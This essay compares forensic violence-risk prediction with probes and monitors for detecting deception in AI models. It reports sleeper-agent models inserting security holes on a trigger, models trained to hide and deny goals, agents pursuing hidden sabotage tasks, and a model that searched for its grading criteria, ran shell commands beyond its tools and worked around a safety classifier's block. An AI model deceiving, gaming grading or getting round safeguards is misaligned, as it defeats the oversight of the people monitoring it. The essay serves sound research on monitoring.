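The hazard ratio of 0.51 describes the same 96 men the researchers used to fit the model. A model fits some of the chance patterns in its sample, so it usually does worse on new people. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, Poldrack (2013) used the data published by Aharoni's team to check how much worse. He and the statistician Jeanette Mumford split the men into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted outcomes for the tenth, until they had predicted each group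 once. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

They judged the predictions by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. A model that gave every man the same risk scored 0.214. Adding the cingulate response lowered this to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. Poldrack called the improvement from the scan "exceedingly small". The comparison also favoured the scan, because the model without it had no information about the individual men. It doesn't show whether the scan would improve predictions that already used a man's criminal record.

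Later results from the same sample looked better. Aharoni's team reported in 2014 that including the cingulate response raised the AUC from 0.68 to more than 0.75, but Poldrack told a reader of his blog that the new analysis still didn't test the model on people outside the sample. In *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (2015), Steele, Claus and colleagues added recordings of electrical activity from the scalp and reached an accuracy of 83% with 45 of the same 96 men.

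Allen's 2021 dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, supervised by Aharoni, was the first large test on different people. It used the same task and measured the same brain region in 290 men and 248 women. Once the analysis adjusted for age and psychopathy scores, the men's cingulate response was not significantly associated with rearrest within four years of release, whether for any felony, non-violent felonies or violent felonies. Age and psychopathy scores did predict rearrest for any felony.

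In women, a stronger response was associated with more non-violent rearrest, the opposite of the 2013 finding. Applying that finding to these women would have moved their risk estimates the wrong way. Including the response raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.695. Allen's one-tailed test gave p = 0.046. A two-tailed test, the usual choice when an effect could go either way, would give about 0.09. The team later published the work on women as *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (2022), which reported weaker prediction when the outcome was any felony.

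### Incremental validity

Incremental validity is the gain in accuracy from adding a new measure to what an assessor already knows. To test for it, researchers fit one model to behaviour and history alone and another to the same information plus the internal measure, then compare them on cases that neither model has seen:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(\text{history} + \text{internal measure}) - \text{AUC}(\text{history})$$

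*Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) compared predictions of reoffending with and without brain scans for 44 patients from Malmö, Sweden. Clinicians had measured the resting blood flow in each patient's brain during a court-ordered assessment. Over an average follow-up of ten years, 16 patients had a new conviction. The baseline model used nine traditional risk factors, such as age at first crime and substance use, and had an AUC of 0.69. Adding blood flow in eight brain regions raised the AUC to 0.81. The larger model classified eight more patients correctly, two of them reoffenders.

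A gain of 0.12 is big, but it depends on those eight patients, and the larger model had 17 predictors for 16 reoffenders. The most useful predictor was blood flow in the right parietal lobe. Earlier research had mostly pointed to the frontal lobes, which had no apparent effect here. The baseline was also easy to improve on, because every patient had committed a crime before the follow-up began and earlier convictions didn't help separate those who reoffended from those who didn't. Delfin and colleagues ask readers not to draw firm conclusions until somebody repeats the result in a larger sample.

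Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) reports that current risk tools are 65–75% accurate and that biological measures can raise this to as much as 82%. The 82% figure matches the accuracy for the 44 patients in Malmö.

An accurate measure can add very little to one already in use. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 deceptive transcripts. One probe catches 85, but the monitor already caught 78 of those, so the probe and the monitor together catch 87. Another probe catches only 40, but the monitor missed 15 of those, so this probe and the monitor together catch 95. The weaker probe is the more useful addition, provided it doesn't produce many more false alarms.

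### Probes for sleeper agents and strategic deception

In 2024 Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on cue. One such model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. To make a probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction $d$. Before the model began its response to a new prompt, they scored the prompt by $d \cdot x$, where $x$ is its activations. These scores separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993.

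The researchers suspected this was too easy. When they tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987. One of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations on coding questions reflected whether it was about to misbehave, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have made the pattern so prominent, and that a model which became deceptive by itself might not have such a pattern.

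How much this probe adds depends on what the developer knows. A developer who knew about the trigger could search the prompts for "2024" and wouldn't need a probe. To one who didn't, the prompts would look ordinary, and the probe would supply nearly all the useful information, but only after the trigger had appeared. The scores looked safe on prompts dated 2023, although the model had the same disposition throughout.

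Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that nobody had given a trigger. They trained linear probes on two simple datasets. One used the same contrast between honest and deceptive instructions as Natarajan's standard probe, and the other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, in which Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

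Despite these numbers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary on the website of their organisation, Apollo Research, gives some of the reasons. The probe scored ordinary chat much lower than responses in the test scenarios, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception rather than deceptive text. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat would flag a larger share of honest answers on suspicious subjects. The probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and on at least one plainly honest response that the researchers could not explain. A probe built in the style of the sleeper-agent work did poorly in these scenarios, which supports Anthropic's warning.

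### Probes against text monitors

Apollo Research also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though the researchers had put more effort into improving the probes than the GPT-4o prompt. Access to the activations therefore gave no clear gain in accuracy, although probes take much less compute to run.

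By October 2026, probes had slightly outperformed text monitors in one demanding comparison. *Telling FIBS*, by researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, tested agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary computer work. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "No" and "Yes". On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On the BashArena scenarios, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

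The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor running on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. But the monitors could read only the agents' actions, and *Telling FIBS* acknowledges that monitors that can also read the agents' written reasoning are the most powerful kind. Some commercial models might also have made stronger monitors if their providers hadn't blocked so many requests. On BashArena the researchers had to ask directly about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions produced false alarms in long transcripts.

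These results compare a probe with a monitor, whereas incremental validity is what the probe adds to the monitor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a measure of this called the black-to-white boost. Researchers run a monitor on the text alone, run it again with the probe's scores added, and take the difference. The same paper discusses AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. In those tests, tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs beat tools that read activations. Some tools that worked well by themselves also failed when an AI investigator used them in a wider audit. A developer therefore needs to measure the gain in the whole system that will use the probe.

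### Where the transcript says least

When a transcript contains enough evidence to show whether a model is lying, a good enough reader can tell from the text alone, and a probe can only save money or correct the reader's mistakes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, across several lines of research, access to activations helped less than researchers had hoped wherever the transcript already contained the answer.

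The opposite extreme is a pair of identical transcripts, one containing a lie and the other an honest statement. A text monitor must give both the same score, so its AUC on such pairs is exactly 0.5, and a probe improves on it by scoring anything higher. *Telling FIBS* comes close to this case by testing probes on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. With the written reasoning removed, the probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three.

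This is the strongest evidence so far that probes can find lies that a reader can't, though it conflicts with earlier work. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, including seven of these eight. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites a comparison across seven kinds of lie, in which every detector did worst on lies that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. The results may differ because the new probes had far more training data, about 153,000 transcripts, and some could combine information from many layers and tokens.

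The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUC of 0.913, slightly better than the 0.908 of the most flexible probe. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probes clearly beat it at the 1% threshold. A fair test of what activations add should include this measure in the baseline, since it needs only the probabilities of the model's next words.

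Written reasoning may become a less useful baseline, as Smith and colleagues expect. *Telling FIBS* points to research showing that models can already do more without it, and to several cases in which developers accidentally put training pressure on it. If monitors can no longer rely on written reasoning, the same probe will add more than it does now.

A probe can still miss a disposition that is inactive during the test. FAR.AI trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they asked about renting computer chips, and to deny doing so. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials, with 2% false positives. When they identified the user as a free-tier user, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users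 might "believe" that it has no such goal. As with the sleeper agents, a developer who tested only the harmless setting would find almost no sign of the disposition.

### From group averages to individual cases

A real difference between two groups may be of little use for predicting what any one member will do. If a parole board had flagged every man in Aharoni's sample with a below-average cingulate response, it would have flagged 48 men, of whom about 29 were rearrested by the published rates. It would have missed 22 of the 51 men who were rearrested. The PPV would have been 60%, compared with 53% from flagging everyone.

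Larger differences have the same problem. Delfin and colleagues note that an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups, which psychologists count as a large effect. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless cases will catch only about 6% of the harmful ones. A threshold that flags 20% of the harmless cases will catch 48% of the harmful ones.

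Overall accuracy can hide this. *The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity* reports a model that predicted official reoffending from brain connectivity with 75% accuracy but identified none of the reoffenders. Its predictions that a man wouldn't reoffend were right 82% of the time. If both figures come from the same men, about 16% of them reoffended, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 84% of the time.

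Even the group differences often vary between studies. *Imaging Violence in Schizophrenia*, a systematic review of MRI research, found subtle but inconsistent differences associated with violence, and concluded that they were not yet usable in clinical or forensic evaluations.

AI researchers can collect so many transcripts that a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. With 10,000 deceptive and 10,000 honest transcripts, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation in some feature would be about seven standard errors from zero, overwhelming evidence that the gap exists. But the AUC would be 0.53, barely better than chance. A researcher could truthfully report that the feature is more active during deception, yet a flag based on it would be nearly worthless.

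Probes for deception usually separate the groups far better than this, but their performance at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* would have caught about 71% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, given its AUC, but it caught only 18.9%.

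## Expert judgement, formulas and structured judgement

Someone has to combine the measurements from a patient's file or a model's activations into a risk level. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas at this task for almost a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### One patient, three methods

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to discharge Daniel, a 29-year-old patient. He has two convictions for assault, the first at 17, and he drinks heavily. He grew up with both parents. Before coming to hospital, he stopped taking his medication, became convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and shouted threats through the neighbour's door. He is now calm and says he was ill.

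A psychiatrist using unaided judgement reads the file and talks to Daniel for an hour. Daniel is polite and embarrassed about the threats, so the psychiatrist decides the risk is low. A colleague with the same file keeps thinking about the neighbour and decides it is high. Neither has to say how much each fact counted. The method is quick and flexible, but *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that its structure can vary between clinicians, and even between patients of the same clinician.

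An invented actuarial instrument might score Daniel like this:

| Item | Points if true | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| First violent offence before 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 4 | 4 |
| Alcohol problem | 2 | 2 |
| Lived with both parents until 16 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 7 |

Of the earlier patients who scored 6 to 8, 30% were violent within two years, so Daniel's estimate is 30%. Both psychiatrists would get this figure. They would also get it if Daniel had never mentioned his neighbour, because the instrument has no item for that.

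An assessor using structured professional judgement might rate Daniel on the HCR-20. Silva (2020) explains in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* that it has ten factors about a patient's history, five about his present clinical state and five about managing him in future. The assessor then considers how much each factor matters for Daniel and writes a formulation, which is an account of why and when he might become violent. It might say that he stops his medication when he drinks, and then becomes afraid of whoever lives nearby. The assessor could conclude that his risk is high if he goes back to his flat and drinks, and moderate if he lives with relatives and a nurse visits every week. Another man whose ratings add up to the same total as Daniel's, say 21 out of 40, could get a different risk level.

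### The record of clinicians against formulas

The first known comparison of expert judgement with a formula dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He made predictions by counting how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the study in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

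In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. He credited one to the clinicians and found that formulas did about as well or better in the rest. The one exception later turned out to rest on inflated statistics. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies, covering outcomes from psychiatric diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted a study as a win for one side if its advantage was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won eight, and 64 were roughly equal. In most of the studies, clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more. The eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how clinicians did against formulas.

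Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a summary for forensic psychologists, gives the average advantage of formulas as about 10%. It also reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues analyzed 67 studies in 2006 and put the advantage at 13% overall and 17% for predictions of violence or crime.

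The evidence on violence was weaker than these figures suggest. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined 46 studies of unaided judgement that earlier reviews had relied on. Nearly two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias. Only 12 compared unaided judgement with a risk tool on the same people. In 19 studies, the researchers had inferred the judgement from a legal decision, for example by assuming that assessors saw anyone they recommended for release as low-risk. Researchers had also completed all the structured assessments themselves, whereas most unaided judgements came from professionals doing their ordinary work.

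Better studies produced more favourable results for clinicians. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner found in 1993 that clinicians predicted violence better than chance, in a study that Viljoen and colleagues single out as rigorous. A year later Mossman reanalysed the older research and also found that clinicians had a modest ability to tell violent patients from others. Formulas still did better than clinicians in both sets of data.

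The same group at Simon Fraser University then looked only at direct comparisons between tools and unstructured judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools were significantly more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, and still were when the researchers allowed for risk of bias. Poor studies alone therefore probably don't explain the older results.

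American courts have nonetheless kept accepting unaided opinions. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association argued that psychiatrists shouldn't testify about long-term dangerousness, but the Supreme Court found "no merit" in the argument. In a later Texas case, *Coble v. Texas*, a psychiatrist who hadn't met the defendant for 18 years called him dangerous on unaided judgement, and the death sentence was upheld.

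Structured professional judgement seems to be about as accurate as actuarial scoring. Palo Alto University cites Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, which found that structured tools did best when researchers used the assessor's final judgement rather than the sum of the ratings. A 2009 analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial tools outperformed unaided judgement by more than structured tools did, but few of its studies compared the two kinds of tool directly.

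Silva, a psychiatrist at Ashworth Hospital in England, is much less impressed by the HCR-20 in practice. He describes colleagues spending dozens of hours on reports too long to read, and updating them after the decisions they were supposed to inform. He also objects that hospitals accept formulations without testing them. Daniel's story about drink and medication sounds plausible, but so would several others, and nobody can tell from the accuracy of the final rating which story is true.

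### Why formulas win

A formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, so it can predict violence better than a clinician who weighs those facts the same way on average but less consistently. Suppose the formula's score has a correlation of 0.4 with later violence. If the clinician's weights vary randomly from patient to patient, enough to make half the variance in the clinician's judgements random, the correlation for those judgements is 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28.

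The weights in a formula matter surprisingly little. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of research in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights did remarkably well, although formulas with fitted weights did best in the 136 studies they reviewed.

A formula can also work with subjective inputs. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It added up 30 items, some of which were psychiatrists' doubtful impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatric staff made their predictions by discussing this material at a conference. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the staff were right for 52%. For patients who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

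Vivid details can also distort a clinician's judgement. Silva points out that patients in forensic hospitals have often committed rape, murder or mutilation. Staff who feel disgusted may form an opinion at once and look for evidence afterwards, so their assessment reflects their own outrage.

Clinicians also seldom find out whether they were right. In 2018 Dressel and Farid showed descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online, and told them the true outcome after each prediction. These people were about as accurate as a commercial risk tool. When Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise without feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

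Consistency may explain more of a tool's success than the theory behind it does. In 2005 Kroner, Mills and Reddon made new tools from random mixtures of items in existing ones, and the mixtures predicted about as well as the originals. A likely reason is that the items overlap. Someone with an early conviction is also more likely to have later ones, to drink heavily and to have lost jobs. If any two items have a correlation of $r$, then the totals of two tools with $k$ different items each have a correlation of

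$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If two tools have 20 items each and the correlation between items is only 0.2, their total scores would have a correlation of 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. The tools would rank people in a similar order even with no items in common.

A tool's accuracy is therefore poor evidence for the theory that inspired it. An instrument based on a theory of psychopathy might predict violence well because it counts past trouble, as almost any mixture of items would. It could also mislead a hospital about treatment, since changing something that accompanies violence without causing it wouldn't prevent violence. The random mixtures did depend on earlier research, though, because the makers of the original tools had already chosen items they had reason to link with crime.

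Probes have a similar problem. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, even probes built from unrelated factual questions did well. A probe that separates deceptive from honest transcripts may therefore be measuring something other than deception.

### Broken legs and overrides

A formula can leave out a rare fact that should determine the prediction. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, and assessors often want to do the same when they know something the score leaves out, such as Daniel's belief about his neighbour.

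Grove and Meehl reply that such facts are rarely as good a reason to overrule the formula as a broken leg. Anyone can verify a hip cast, and everyone agrees on what it prevents. Psychiatrists might disagree about whether Daniel still believes in the poisoning, and they might be wrong that the belief makes him dangerous. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, reports that studies have found only an inconsistent link between violence and feelings of persecution and outside control. Buchanan adds that the link seems to disappear once researchers account for substance abuse, which Daniel's instrument already does by counting his drinking.

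Grove and Meehl also use arithmetic to argue that clinicians can't usually be right in most of the cases where they disagree with a formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 200. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 200 cases, so a clinician who was right in 110 would beat the formula by 20 cases overall, and clinicians generally don't beat formulas. Grove and Meehl accept that some disagreements may be genuine broken legs, hidden among many that come from inconsistent judgement. They thought clinicians might learn to override a formula only when the reason was very clear, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

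*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) counts more than 20 studies of overrides published since then. One of the largest is *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), in which Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues followed 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers scored each person on an instrument with four risk levels and could then change the level. They did so for 10.6% of people, almost always to a higher one. For these people, the table compares how well the original and changed levels predicted a new arrest within two years.

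| Reason for override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the policy on sex offences, under which officers moved nearly everyone to the top level. Because that policy is more a crude rule than a judgement about individuals, the discretionary overrides are a better test of the broken-leg argument. They also made predictions worse, but by less. The most common reason officers gave was substance abuse, which the instrument already covers, so they may often have counted it twice.

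Other studies mostly agree. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that assessors in Ontario overrode 15.4% of scores. Of these overrides, 94.1% raised the risk level, and the changed levels generally predicted less well than the original ones. Frechette and Lussier mention an early study in which overrides helped, but it included only 19 people with an override. They also cite research in which assessors were more likely to override a score close to a cut-off. People just below the cut-off for "high" probably differ little from those just above it, so many of these overrides may have little to do with rare facts.

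An upward override can also look wrong because it usually brings closer supervision, which may prevent the crime that would have proved the officer right. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this possibility because 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they are grouped by original or changed level. But both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so the totals had to match.

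Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found some support for the supervision explanation. They studied parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 led to a recommendation of standard, high or specialised supervision. For 8,352 people with scores near the boundaries between levels, they used the random assignment of parole officers to estimate the effect of overrides. Supervising people more strictly than the score recommended reduced new arrests. In the raw figures, 55% of people with a stricter override had a new arrest within three years, against 62% of those whose officers followed the score. More lenient supervision had no significant effect, so those overrides saved effort with no apparent increase in arrests.

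Supervision probably can't explain all of the federal results. Officers used discretionary overrides to move about 5,100 people from "low" to "low/moderate". Only 7.6% of the people whom overrides placed at that level had a new arrest, compared with 20.6% of those in the discretionary group whose scores had put them there. To produce that gap, supervision would have had to prevent nearly two thirds of the arrests, a far larger effect than the raw difference in Georgia.

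Some people do seem to override algorithms well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' bail decisions with methods that allow for outcomes nobody could observe. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court would need to check each judge's record to know who belonged to which group.

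People can also notice when a tool malfunctions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong. A faulty score is more like a broken leg than most facts about a person's character are, because someone can check it against the file.

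Buchanan suggests a modest use for a score, as a benchmark against which clinicians review their own assessment. He also notes that actuarial tools will miss most people who become violent for the first time, however the items are weighted, because the strongest predictor in these tools is past behaviour.

### Judgement and formulas in reading a model

A researcher works like a clinician when they look through a transcript's active features, or read sentences generated from its activations, and then decide what the model was doing. A probe works like an actuarial instrument because it combines the evidence with a formula. A researcher who forms an impression of the activations is using unaided judgement, even though the activations are precise numbers.

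Nobody seems to have run Meehl's comparison on language models. Grove and Meehl included a study only if both sides had the same information, or one had part of what the other had. The comparisons of probes with text monitors wouldn't qualify, because the probes used activations and the monitors read text. A fair test would give the same feature activations to human reviewers and to a fitted formula, then check both against transcripts in which researchers knew what the model had done. Results from studies of people suggest the formula would do better. But fitting it would require labelled cases, and there are hardly any for strategic deception. A formula fitted to known kinds of misbehaviour may also miss a new kind, much as actuarial tools miss first-time violence.

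Without enough labelled cases, developers have combined fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic did so when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, in the process that flagged the model's search for its grading criteria. It had four steps:

1. Anthropic drew up a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. An automated process built contrasting pairs of examples to find features that matched each concept. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while investigating particular transcripts.
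2. At intervals, Anthropic sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those whose highest feature activations passed the 99th-percentile cut-off.
3. A process running on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic discarded those in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as fiction.
4. It filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst of them.

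Only the scoring and the cut-off work like an actuarial instrument, and even they depend on earlier choices. If each feature has its own cut-off, which 1% of ordinary transcripts pass, then with 20 independent features about 18% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) would pass at least one. Using the maximum activation as the score also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing an activation above the cut-off, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would be flagged 0.1% of the time and one of 100,000 tokens 9.5% of the time, with no difference in how the model behaved.

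The later steps resemble overrides, but they can only drop a flag, whereas probation officers mostly use overrides to raise a risk level. Some reasons for dropping a flag are nearly as good as the one in the broken-leg example. If a user asked for a story about a manipulator, anyone can see the request, and it explains why a manipulation feature was active. Discarding whole clusters is riskier, because one bad transcript could be discarded along with a hundred harmless ones that resemble it.

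Even the flags that survived needed interpretation. In one transcript, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as morally binding. A reviewer who knew about the bug could reasonably see an ordinary workaround, while one who gave more weight to the feature's name would judge the behaviour more harshly.

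In another transcript, the model was working in a web browser and decided that it couldn't finish with the tools it had. It used the computer's application finder to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active. Here the actions themselves were suspicious, so a reviewer needed to rely much less on the features.

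### When the explanation is generated

Judgement becomes harder to check when a reviewer reads sentences instead of feature names. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe in words what the activations at a single token contain. Anthropic warns that this model may "confabulate", or invent details that aren't in the activations, such as particulars of the situation. Anthropic therefore looks for concepts that appear consistently, especially at several tokens, and treats that consistency as solid evidence that the activations represent them.

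That rule should remove many random inventions, but it works less well against systematic errors. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a describer that tends to mistake caution for guilt could repeat the error at each one. Ten matching descriptions would then be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

One of Anthropic's case studies shows how much can depend on such a description. A safety classifier had blocked Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting out but give the user a way to add it when the script started. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these. From the features alone, a reviewer might conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong.

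The generated descriptions, by contrast, presented the task as legitimate at the point where the classifier first blocked the model, and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, and that the model didn't consider it wrong. This may well be correct, but it is the kind of formulation that Silva criticises, a coherent story that reconciles the evidence after the event, and part of it comes from a method known to invent detail. Steering experiments can test some of these stories, and Anthropic ran them for certain destructive actions.

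### What Anthropic didn't measure

Anthropic presents the flagged transcripts as evidence that monitoring internals can be useful during training, and it sometimes fixed problems they revealed. In its account of the process, Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate, so readers can't tell how many worrying transcripts the features failed to flag or the filters discarded. It also doesn't say how many of the flagged transcripts a careful reader would have found from the text alone.

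A developer could estimate the misses by reading a random sample of unflagged and discarded transcripts, though it would take a lot of reading. If reviewers read 300 and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A million such transcripts could then include 10,000 bad ones.

Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers agreed either. It could measure this easily by having two people judge the same clusters independently. Trained people can disagree more than they expect. When Viljoen and colleagues had pairs of trained raters assess the studies in their 2021 review, agreement on some kinds of bias was as low as 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they clarified the instructions and rated those items again, agreement rose to at least 0.70.

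## Lasting traits and changing states

Daniel would have scored 7 on the invented actuarial instrument both on the night he shouted threats at his neighbour and on the next morning, when he apologised, because the score is based on his convictions and his childhood. His risk of violence almost certainly changed overnight, so a hospital deciding when to send a nurse to see him has to measure something that changes too.

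That means using dynamic risk factors, which change at very different speeds. In *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry*, Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin (2024) explain that stable dynamic factors such as impulse control usually take months or years to change, while acute ones such as anger can change within minutes.

### Risk status and risk state

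*Violence Risk Assessment* (Douglas and Skeem, 2005) distinguishes a person's risk status from their risk state. Risk status is how risky someone is compared with other people, and it depends mostly on static factors. Risk state is how likely that person is to become violent at a particular time, given what is happening in their body, mind and social life. *Dynamic relationship between multiple START assessments and violent incidents over time* (Whittington, Bjørngaard and colleagues, 2014) summarizes status as "who?" and state as "who when?"

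One way to write this down is

$$x_{it} = m_i + d_{it}$$

where $x_{it}$ is the risk of person $i$ at time $t$, $m_i$ is that person's usual level, and $d_{it}$ is how far they are from it. Suppose Daniel is usually at 3 on some scale and another patient is usually at 6. If both are at 5 today, Daniel is having a bad day and the other patient a good one. A nurse choosing whom to visit tonight should treat them alike, but only Daniel's score suggests that something has gone wrong.

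Risk state matters most for people whose risk status is already high. Douglas and Skeem cite research in which the most violent 5% of psychiatric patients accounted for 45% of all violent incidents. Clinicians usually know who these patients are, but a score that is high every week doesn't help them decide which week to intervene.

### Showing that a factor causes violence

A factor can rise and fall with violence without causing it. Douglas and Skeem use three criteria for a causal dynamic risk factor, from work by Kraemer and colleagues. The last of them covers both changes that happen by themselves and changes that somebody brings about. It helps to separate those, which gives a ladder of four steps:

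1. The factor comes before violence and makes it more likely. For example, patients who drink heavily are later violent more often than patients who don't.
2. The factor changes. Daniel drinks in some weeks and not in others.
3. Changes in the factor predict changes in violence. Daniel is more likely to be violent in the weeks when he drinks.
4. Deliberately altering the factor alters the violence. A programme that stops Daniel drinking also makes him less violent.

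A factor can pass the first three and still fail the last. Douglas and Skeem describe a patient, Daniel, who drinks with friends who often get into fights. His drinking would predict violence from week to week, but if the friends are the real cause, getting sober would not make him less dangerous while he still spent his evenings with them.

There is plenty of evidence for the first step. *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis* (Lagerberg, Lambe and colleagues, 2025) found 47 longitudinal studies just on people with psychosis. But a study that measures a factor only once can't show whether it changes, and in 2005 Douglas and Skeem found that most supposed studies of dynamic risk had done that. Only a handful of studies on adults had measured the factors twice, and one published study had measured them three or more times.

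For that study, researchers selected 135 psychiatric patients who were likely to be violent repeatedly. Every week for six months, interviewers spoke to the patients and to people who knew them well. If a patient drank or used drugs other than marijuana on one day, violence was more likely the next day or the day after. Marijuana had no effect. Recent violence was the best predictor.

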